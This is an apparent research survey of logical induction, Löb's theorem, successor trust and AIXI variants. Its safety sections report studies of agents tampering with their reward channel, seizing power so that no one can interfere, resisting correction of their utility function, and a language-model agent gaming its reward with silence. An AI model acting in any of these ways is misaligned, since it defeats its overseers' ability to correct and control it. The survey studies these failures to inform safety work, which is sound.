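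There is no contradiction, because L is definitely either true or false each day. Anyone with enough computing power can check which by calculating the price to enough decimal places. A reflective oracle avoids the same paradox by answering at random. A logical inductor sets its prices without randomness and relies instead on traders that can't react sharply to tiny differences in price.

### Trusting later prices

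Today's price of a sentence also comes to match the price the inductor expects it to have later. Suppose the inductor thinks there is a 20% chance that a sentence will cost 90 cents next year and an 80% chance that it will cost 15 cents. Today's price should then be about

0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 15 = 30 cents

The self-trust theorem is about what the inductor would believe if it learned its own later price. Roughly,

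price now of S, given that the later price of S is above p ≥ p

If the inductor learned that next year's price would be above 95 cents, it would therefore price the 30-cent sentence at 95 cents or more today. It defers to its later self, which will have processed more theorems and computed for longer, even though it can't reproduce those computations now. Like the other guarantees, this one holds only approximately, and only for sequences of sentences as n grows.

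A logical inductor should not defer completely to its later self. Let S be the sentence "The price of S next year will be below 50 cents." If next year's price is exactly 50 cents, S is false, so today's inductor should give S a probability near 0 on that condition. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state the theorem with a gradual cutoff instead of a sharp one. Given only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor assigns S a probability of about 50%. It can still expect to do better than its later self on paradoxical sentences.

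### Löb's theorem and the approval of successors

Trust is harder for an agent that relies on proof. Suppose an agent acts only after proving that an action is safe, and it is considering building a faster successor that uses the same rule and axioms. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because the successor is meant to handle situations the agent hasn't thought through. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a driving route through a new city without planning every step. The agent needs a general principle that any action the successor proves to be safe is in fact safe.

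Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, prevents the agent from proving this principle in general. If a theory such as Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. The agent can therefore prove the principle only for actions that it can already prove safe without the successor.

The proof uses a sentence R that refers to itself: "If R is provable, then S."

1. Suppose R is provable. The theory can check the proof, so it also proves "R is provable". From these two it proves S.
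2. The theory can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if R is provable, then S is provable".
3. By assumption it also proves "if S is provable, then S". Together these give "if R is provable, then S".
4. That last sentence is R. So R is provable, and by the first step S is too.

If S is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

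The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

An agent could also trust its successors without a proof, but it would then risk the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and each day it trusts its later self to make sure the button gets pressed. It can then put off pressing it forever.

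A logical inductor avoids Löb's theorem because it never adopts the rule that whatever it proves is true. Instead, it uses the weaker rule that whatever it will later find 95% likely is about 95% likely. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An inductor can also learn to trust its axioms to some extent. If the axioms are consistent, then for any computable function f, the price of "no proof of at most f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction" approaches $1 as n grows. The price of "no proof of any length leads to a contradiction" stays below $1 even in the limit.

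So a computable reasoner can trust its later beliefs without becoming inconsistent. But the theorem covers only forecasts by the same inductor. A successor might forecast perfectly but pursue different goals, and the theorem gives no reason to approve or reject that successor.

Demski and colleagues study actions directly. They define trust so that an agent trusts a later agent if it would not prefer to modify that agent. Their agents use updateless decision theory, choosing whatever they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. One version chooses a complete policy at the start. If rewards depend only on outward behavior, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without self-modification produces the same behavior. They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation chooses the whole policy, so the agent never has to trust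 a separate decision.

A second version chooses one action at a time, but then its choices may be poorly coordinated. Suppose the agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and is told that it is now choosing for the second time. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability g, the expected payoff is 10g dollars for green and 5(1 − g) for red, so it presses red whenever g is below 1/3. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues can rule this out by assuming that the agent faces no such coordination problems, but they call that assumption bold and unjustifiable.

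Two lines of work try to connect these results with logical induction. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces exact knowledge of the agent's later choices with learned forecasts. Any forecasting error carries over in full to the conclusion, so the errors must shrink to zero across all the modifications the agent might make. According to *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the research training program MATS, Demski's current project uses one inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent AI progress, to study when one should trust the other.

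### Programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. To see why, let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each program will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes S true. Peano arithmetic can verify this, so it proves "if S is provable, then S". By Löb's theorem it also proves S, so both FairBots cooperate.

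This FairBot may search forever. Andrew Critch showed that two copies that search only proofs of up to k characters also cooperate if k is large enough. Levine lists finding the required k for a specific proof system as an open problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs of cooperation between programs with such limits, checked in the proof assistant Lean 4.

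If P relies on a logical inductor's price while it waits for a proof, as Levine suggests, it still needs a rule for acting on that price. The obvious rule is to cooperate in round n exactly when that day's price of "the copy cooperates in round n" is above 50 cents. If both programs follow this rule, a price near $1 is accurate because both cooperate, but a price near $0 is also accurate because both defect. No trader can make much money in either case, so accurate pricing does not by itself lead to cooperation. Two FairBots always cooperate, because the proof that they do so does not depend on either program's predictions.

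### Five dollars or ten

Garrabrant and colleagues state that their algorithm does not make decisions, not even about what to think about. It keeps assigning probabilities to all logical sentences, and someone who wants to know the probability of one conjecture can't direct it to work on that conjecture or on related questions.

An obvious way to build an agent from a logical inductor is to have it compute the expected payoff given each possible action and choose the action with the highest. But if the agent is a deterministic program, this has the same problem with counterfactuals as functional decision theory, because "I take action A" is a false mathematical statement for every action the agent doesn't take. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly have said what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but once a proof was known, any statement could be derived from that assumption.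 Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that an inductor gives reasonable answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true.

The standard test case is an agent that cares only about money and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If it is certain that it will take the $5, calculating the expected value of taking the $10 means dividing by zero. An agent that uses proofs can even prove that taking the $10 would earn it nothing.

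Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let S be the sentence "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0".

Suppose S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the five, so it gets $5 and the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten and a false statement implies anything. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem S is provable. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the five. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof is valid.

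The agent can avoid the problem in this case by searching the shortest proofs first and acting on whatever it finds, because it then easily proves that each bill is worth its face value. But in worlds that are harder to predict, the proof of each action's true value gets longer, while the misleading proof hardly does.

The same thing can happen with prices. Suppose the trader with most of the money in a market bets that the agent gets $5 if it takes the five and $0 if it takes the ten. Each bet is void if its condition is false. The agent sees the resulting prices and takes the five. The first bet was correct and the second is void, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat both bets the next day. Poorer traders who know that the ten is worth $10 can't move the price far, and they never profit because their bets are void too. Some logical inductors will therefore lead the agent to take the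 five forever.

Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally would expose the false bet, provided the agent can't predict when it will do so. But random actions can mislead the agent, as they can mislead the twins in the prisoner's dilemma. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not foresee or punish one random theft, so exploring would teach the applicant that stealing is profitable, even though an applicant who stole on purpose would not get the job.

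### Agents that test promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid the question of what reward untaken actions would have produced by defining rewards only for the option the agent chooses. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward for its choice, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent considers a class of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward in every round. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

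- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the hypothesis's record, the total of rewards minus promises over those tests, falls without limit.

If a hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.9 but following it yields 0.5, its record falls by 0.4 at every test, so the agent may reject it forever. The agent can reject a hypothesis only finitely often if the reward is always at least as high as predicted, because the record then never falls.

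This resolves the choice between the bills. Scale the rewards so that the ten pays 1 and the five pays 0.5. The hypothesis "take the ten and get 1" is always correct, so the agent's estimate must eventually reach 1. The agent can't overestimate in the long run, so its average reward must also approach 1, which requires taking the ten in almost every round. A hypothesis that the ten is worthless can't prevent this, because the agent has to test the more optimistic hypothesis by taking the ten.

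The criterion also handles a problem that makes a logically omniscient agent contradict itself. In this problem, option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this round and 0 otherwise. If an omniscient agent knew which option it would choose, the other would be better. An agent that meets the criterion learns to choose A almost always, because following "take A and get 0.5" does yield 0.5, while B pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

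The main theorem is that a program can meet the criterion. The program holds an auction in each round, in which hypotheses bid up to the reward they promise but no more than their current wealth. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance in each round, so none is excluded forever. In one version, hypothesis i gets 1/(n × i²) in round n. The allowances over the first 1,000 rounds then total about 12.3, so the agent overestimates its reward by at most about 0.012 per round on average.

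The auction takes only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some extra time is unavoidable, because outside trivial cases, no agent that runs within a given time limit can cover every hypothesis that runs within the same limit.

They also show that if an efficient program can identify an option that pays at least a given amount, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that amount. A similar result covers options whose payoffs look random to every efficient program. If one option pays a binary digit far along in π and another pays a known amount, the agent learns to take the digit when the known amount is below 0.5, assuming it can't predict the digits.

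When two such agents play each other, they can settle arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player can guarantee 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 3, so the agents can settle close to mutual cooperation even though neither considers future rounds. The theorem shows only that some pairs of agents cooperate, and other pairs that meet the same criterion end up close to mutual defection.

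The theory's agent ignores how its choice affects later rounds. It also doesn't assign probabilities to sentences, so it lacks the coherence of a logical inductor, although Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors with added randomness could be used to build agents like theirs.

Its guarantees also hold only in the limit, so the agent can choose badly for a very long time. Suppose that with the allowances above, hypothesis 1 recommends the five, hypothesis 10 recommends the ten, and no others bid. Hypothesis 1 can bid 0.5 from the start, so the agent takes the five until hypothesis 10's allowances add up to more than 0.5, which takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. If hypothesis 2 recommended the ten instead, the agent would switch after about four rounds.

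Testing a hypothesis can also be dangerous. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for opening a door that might lead to a trap, the agent may have to open the door again and again to keep rejecting it.

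## What safety results have been proved with these models?

The main safety results concern variants of AIXI, the only one of the three models that is itself an agent with a goal. Some describe how these agents would tamper with their reward or rewrite themselves. Others are designs for agents that provably avoid certain kinds of harm.

### An agent that can edit what it sees

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. Every observation passes through the box, and part of each action is a program that the box uses to alter observations. The box represents any shortcut that gives an agent control over its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

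AIXI's reward is part of its percepts, so an agent like AIXI can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let p be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

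p > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, a probability just above two thirds is enough.

Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others. The first has a goal defined by its observations and values success half as much for each step of delay. It will fake the observations if that is quicker, even when the box is unlikely to work. For example, if faking takes one step and the real work takes ten, it will choose the box if it thinks the box has more than a 1/512 chance of working. The second agent scores points for correct predictions, so it will feed itself predictable observations. Only the third, which tries to learn as much as possible, avoids constant use of the box, because observations it wrote itself teach it nothing. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This conclusion seems premature, because their argument shows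 that such an agent would seek real data, but not that it would avoid harming people to get it.

In another version, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. An agent that gets the maximum reward from the box can lose it only if its code changes. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the agent's program either stays intact or turns into one that earns nothing. The best reward-maximizing agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. Ring and Orseau support most of these results with informal arguments, not theorems, and assume that the agent has already learned about the box.

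### Why an agent would test its reward channel

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an advanced agent would discover such shortcuts for itself. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit all the agent's data so far. Either the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the first hypothesis. From then on, the agent's best plan is to control what the camera reads and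 stop anyone from interfering.

The argument makes six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. It forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out regarding the box hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
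5. Its available actions include some way to gain enough power to secure its reward, and it can find one.
6. It can beat weaker opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen singles out as critical that the agent takes the camera hypothesis seriously and has some way to gain power. The third assumption seems to explain why an agent seeking reward would tamper with it, while the fifth and sixth make the tampering catastrophic. Suppose the agent has a million steps left, expects 0.6 per step from improving the world, and could get 1 per step by controlling the camera. It would be worth giving up one step's reward to test the camera hypothesis if that hypothesis has a probability above about 1 in 670,000. If the hypothesis took 30 more bits to describe than its rival, its probability would be about one in a billion, and the agent would never run the test.

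Cohen thinks a chess program is in this position, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes Earth, a computer and a reward signal that someone could intercept. But if an agent needs a detailed model of computers and cameras for its work, the camera hypothesis adds little complexity. The argument also fails when the horizon is short. With five steps left, the agent in the example would need to give the camera hypothesis a probability of about 0.38 before testing it would increase expected reward.

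Covering the camera during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count" may not teach the agent the difference. Those examples also fit a revised camera hypothesis, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen says enough of these exceptions might make the camera hypothesis too complex to consider, and would like someone to investigate this.

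Cohen and Hutter summarized the argument in The Decoder and concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion depends on all six assumptions, so a designer can try to avoid it by breaking any of them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers a related danger. When the reward is computed by a program that learns from human feedback, the agent may find that it can supply its own update and replace the program with one that always returns the maximum reward.

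### Is reward the goal or a signal?

When AIXI Labs, a new safety organization that studies variants of AIXI, announced its plans in July 2026, a commenter objected to this way of modelling reward. The commenter argued that developers use reward as a signal to bring about the behavior they want, while AIXI and its relatives solve a problem in which reward never had to communicate anything. In the commenter's view, it is therefore unsurprising that people cannot convey what they mean to such agents through any way of giving rewards.

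The commenter thinks a better model is an assistance game, in which the agent tries to help a person whose preferences it has to infer. People know that everything they see passes through their eyes, yet they still learn what others want. The commenter added that, in practice, developers train models on human text and then reward them for short episodes through a fairly secure channel. Short episodes are easier to judge, and training on human text may make it easier to predict how a model will generalize. Developers would give up this approach only for another that also conveys their intentions.

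Cohen had already responded in the interview to the related objection that training selects for behavior and need not produce an agent that wants reward. He argued that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out what counts as success in each. To do this, it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. In reply to another comment on the announcement, AIXI Labs said it would not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI and would, if anything, argue against it.

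The objection is correct that a theorem about reward maximizers doesn't show that present training methods produce them. But this doesn't refute the 2022 argument, whose conclusion is conditional on its assumptions. If training on human text makes a model favor the intended meaning of its rewards, the third assumption is false and the conclusion no longer follows. Whether that bias would last through training on much longer tasks is an empirical question.

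### When an ideal agent keeps its goals

An agent that can edit its own code might change its goal instead of its inputs. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model this by having each action both affect the world and choose the agent's next policy or utility function. A utility function scores histories, as reward does, but it can use any rule to score them.

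One example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It might win 60% of its games with its present utility function but only 5% with the new one. Whether it types the command depends on how it values future outcomes.

| How the agent values the future | Keep the goal | Replace the goal | Choice |
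|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it will have then ("hedonistic") | 0.6 | 1 | Replace |
| By its present goal, ignoring how the change affects its later moves ("ignorant") | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| By its present goal, predicting its later moves correctly ("realistic") | 0.6 | 0.05 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues prove that these patterns hold in general. Agents like AIXI, which are designed as if their actions could never affect the agents themselves, are typically ignorant and may damage themselves by accident.

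Under the theorem about realistic agents, if the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by the original utility function. The agent gives every percept positive probability, so picking a successor that would act worse after some percept would lower its expected utility, and an optimal policy wouldn't do that. The successor is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to its own successor. The theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties, whereas Bill Hibbard had proved in 2012 only that some optimal policy doesn't modify itself.

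The safety result assumes that the agent knows the exact consequences of every modification, so the agent avoids the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for agents that have to prove a successor safe. The result also assumes that nothing else can rewrite the agent. It protects only the utility function, so the chess agent might still alter the program that reports who won.

Everitt and colleagues point out that keeping a goal is good only if the goal is right. If the designers want to correct a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist. If they meant the agent to learn its utility function gradually, it will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. It may also switch off exploration, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

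### A pessimist with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that avoids causing new kinds of events, even if nobody can list the bad ones in advance. A mentor, such as a person, can choose an action on the agent's behalf.

At each step, the agent selects hypotheses about the environment in order of their current probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It prefers the policy whose lowest expected reward under any of these hypotheses is highest.

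To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one hypothesis about the environment and one about the mentor at random from its beliefs. It then calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were true. The mentor acts if that reward exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is 0.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much as the mentor would, while the probability of asking for help goes to zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet. If μ is the true environment, w(μ) is its prior weight and c is a positive constant that depends on E, then

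probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − β) / (c × w(μ))

The proof uses a hypothesis that matches the true environment until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter used the same kind of threat to build the dogmatic priors that trap AIXI, but here it helps keep the agent safe. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish this hypothesis from the true environment, so its weight remains a fixed fraction c of the true environment's weight. If β is close enough to 1, the hypothesis stays among those the agent considers, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. The bound allows for the small chance that misleading observations push the true environment's weight too low.

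If the true environment has a prior weight of 1/100 and c is 1/1,000, β has to be at least 0.9999999 to keep the risk below 1%. The real world would presumably start with a far smaller weight. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true environment's weight rises before the agent takes over.

The theorem applies to harmless unprecedented events as well as harmful ones. For example, reaching step 1,000 is unprecedented, and if the agent considers the hypothesis that rewards stop there, it has to ask the mentor what to do at that step. A more pessimistic agent considers more such hypotheses. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer protects against it, because the event has a precedent.

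Even so, the agent can outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which pays 1, and tails, which pays 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. With high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never takes an action the mentor would never take, as long as a program can recognize such actions within the theorem's time and memory limits.

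These results require the agent's hypothesis classes to contain the true environment and the mentor's policy. The environment class must also contain the threatening version of the true environment for each event the theorem covers. Real rewards must always stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent never observes the zero rewards it acts to avoid. Nobody could run the agent with a rich hypothesis class, and the theorems about its performance do not bound how long it will take to match the mentor.

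### Why an imitator makes a weak limit

Developers who train a language model with rewards often limit how far it can move from the base model they started with, which learned to predict human text. They usually measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained model is the agent, KL(agent‖base) is the average, over the agent's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for the action to the base model's. It is large if the agent often does things to which the base model assigns very low probability.

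*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit can fail if the base model is a Bayesian imitator of trusted people. Suppose a trusted employee would never delete the company's backups, but the imitator hasn't seen enough to be sure and gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always deletes them is only about 10 bits from the imitator, but infinitely far from the employee.

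Their main theorem supposes that a simple event E has just happened for the first time. Then there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward and whose divergence from the imitator, over the whole rest of its life, is at most roughly

Δ = bits to describe the reward rule + bits to describe E + bits for one further number + a constant

The additional number combines the target reward with the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. It may also have a short description if that probability follows a simple pattern.

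For any hypothesis about how the trusted person acts, there is another that says the person acts the same way until E and then maximizes reward. Describing the switch takes at most Δ extra bits, so this second hypothesis has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. The person's behavior before E can't lower that ratio, because both hypotheses predict it equally well. An open-minded imitator therefore gives the reward-maximizing policy a probability of about 2^−Δ or more after E, whatever the person is really like. If Δ is 50, a one-time divergence of 50 bits from the imitator is enough for the agent to maximize reward indefinitely. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00005 bits per action, which would look like a very tight limit.

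More training data hardly helps. It can rule out a switch at events that have already happened, but simple new events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda introduced in 2022. It keeps a set of its most probable hypotheses about the person it imitates, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses give action A probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 1, and action B probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The imitator takes A with probability 0.7, never takes B, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

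If the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is within the same divergence of the person. For any δ above zero, a small enough threshold for entering the set keeps the true description in it forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability of asking for help goes to zero, because the sum of its cube over time is finite. The number of requests could still be infinite, for example if the probability shrank like one over the square root of time.

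### From the theorems to language models

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the 2024 argument on Mixtral-8x7B, then a nearly state-of-the-art open model. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, an agent built on Mixtral wrote the teacher's lines and the original Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent's reward was higher when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits.

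With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and gave the agent a reward of 0.5 each time. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same behavior, with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

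A divergence budget of 10 nats lets an agent adopt behavior that the base model would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. So the base model probably allowed behavior that the people who produced its data would hardly ever show, as the theory predicts. Longer conversations with the same total budget contained at least as large a share of silences, which suggests that developers should monitor total divergence rather than the average per token.

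The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. It also did not test an important step in the theorem, that reward-maximizing behavior is simple because a short program can search for it, because silence is simple without any such search. Mixtral could not have carried out a dangerous reward-maximizing plan, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show that it leads to catastrophe.

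The constructive theorems are further from practice. A language model isn't a mixture over a list of programs, so it has no ready set of hypotheses from which to take the worst case, and nobody can check that such a set would include the true one. The pessimistic agent also needs an explicit model of its environment, but most practical reinforcement learning, as Kim and Lee note, learns values or policies directly without one. Finally, the agent is modelled as separate from its environment, so the theorem about which actions it chooses doesn't cover hardware that carries out a different action.

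AIXI Labs plans to develop Cohen's conservative agents further and adapt them to systems based on language models. It expects this to need new machine learning research, and thinks success is plausible only if alignment turns out to be easy and there is somewhat more time before superintelligence.

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to approximate the pessimistic imitator, so they could not test it. They suggested that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but hesitated to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. If all the models shared a blind spot, each might give the same dangerous action a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the lowest of their estimates would then also be 1 in 1,000.

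## How far have the models been brought within finite computation?

AIXI has the longest history of attempts at a version that could run. Hutter described one in the paper that introduced AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). It is now known as AIXItl, where t is the limit on computing time per step and l is the limit on program length in bits.

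### AIXItl

Hutter's later account, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains why it achieves little to limit AIXI's mixture to environments whose programs have at most l bits and run for at most t steps. The planning formula is unchanged, so computing it still requires going through every sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon. In chess, the agent would be guaranteed to match only players that search by brute force, and those play badly at any reasonable speed.

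AIXItl searches over policies instead of plans. Each program it considers outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward, under AIXI's mixture, if that program controlled the agent from then on.

1. Before the first step, it goes through every string of a fixed length and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates its value.
2. It discards the proved programs that are longer than l bits.
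3. At each step, it runs every remaining program for at most t steps. A program that hasn't answered by then counts as claiming zero.
4. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

At every step, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as that of any program within the limits. Its running time per step is proportional to 2^l × t. If l is 100 bits, enough for about 12 characters of text, there are around 10³⁰ programs. A machine that ran 10¹⁸ of them per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. A machine a million times faster could handle programs only 20 bits longer in the same time.

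The setup takes even longer, because checking proofs of up to k bits takes time proportional to k² × 2^k, and a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program itself.

AIXItl also excludes programs that act well but have no short proof of how much reward they will earn, such as a trained neural network that plays a game superbly. Hutter adds that the winning program can change from step to step, so a program may have to continue a strategy that another one started.

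### Monte Carlo AIXI

In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), Veness, Ng and colleagues presented what they called the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It replaces AIXI's set of all programs with prediction suffix trees, which give odds for the next bit based on the most recent bits of the history. A method called context tree weighting averages exactly over all such trees up to a fixed depth, giving more weight to smaller trees, and the work per step doesn't grow as the history gets longer. Instead of computing the full planning formula, the agent samples hundreds or thousands of possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones.

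The fuller account, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), tested the agent on small problems whose rules it had to learn. In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger (−100) and the other a pot of gold (+10). Listening carries a reward of −1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door reported safe has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two matching reports, the agent can be 97% sure where the tiger is, and the expected reward rises to about 6.7. A good agent therefore listens more than once before opening a door. In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and must stand up before it can open a door.

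| Task | Steps of experience | Search time per move | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
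| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

These scores are close to the best possible. In Kuhn poker, for example, the most anyone can average against that opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. The tree search made little difference on most tasks, but on Extended Tiger a planner that carefully considered only its first action averaged −0.97. The agent also played a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ underlying states and saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

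One guarantee still partly holds. With a long enough horizon, the agent's average reward should approach the optimum in any environment where the next percept depends in a fixed way on the last n steps and no action can permanently rule out a situation, which excludes traps. The researchers admit that their argument is not completely rigorous, and the program they ran looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead. AIXI explores exactly as much as its beliefs justify, but calculating that amount over a realistic horizon required too much computation, so the program took random actions instead, at first almost all the time. The researchers also thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

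### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, later trained neural networks to imitate the mixture. They fed random programs to a universal computer and trained the networks to predict its output bit by bit. A network that minimizes average logarithmic loss on such data predicts exactly as the Bayesian mixture over the programs does. To keep the data computable, they capped each program's length, running time and output. If the caps rise without limit, and the network can represent and find the best predictor, its predictions converge to the normalized version of Solomonoff's.

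They call that last assumption unrealistic, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Larger networks did better, and large Transformers trained on program output transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks. On data from random suffix trees, the largest networks matched context tree weighting, the optimal predictor for such data. This is good evidence that a network can learn to behave like a Bayesian mixture when the mixture is fairly simple. Networks can't be checked this way against the mixture over all programs, because nobody can compute its predictions.

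*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows how much a small training error can worsen predictions. Suppose a predictor's expected total loss, on data drawn from the mixture, is within η bits of the best possible. In a world with prior weight w, the mixture's total squared error is at most about log₂(1/w), and the predictor's can be larger by about η/w.

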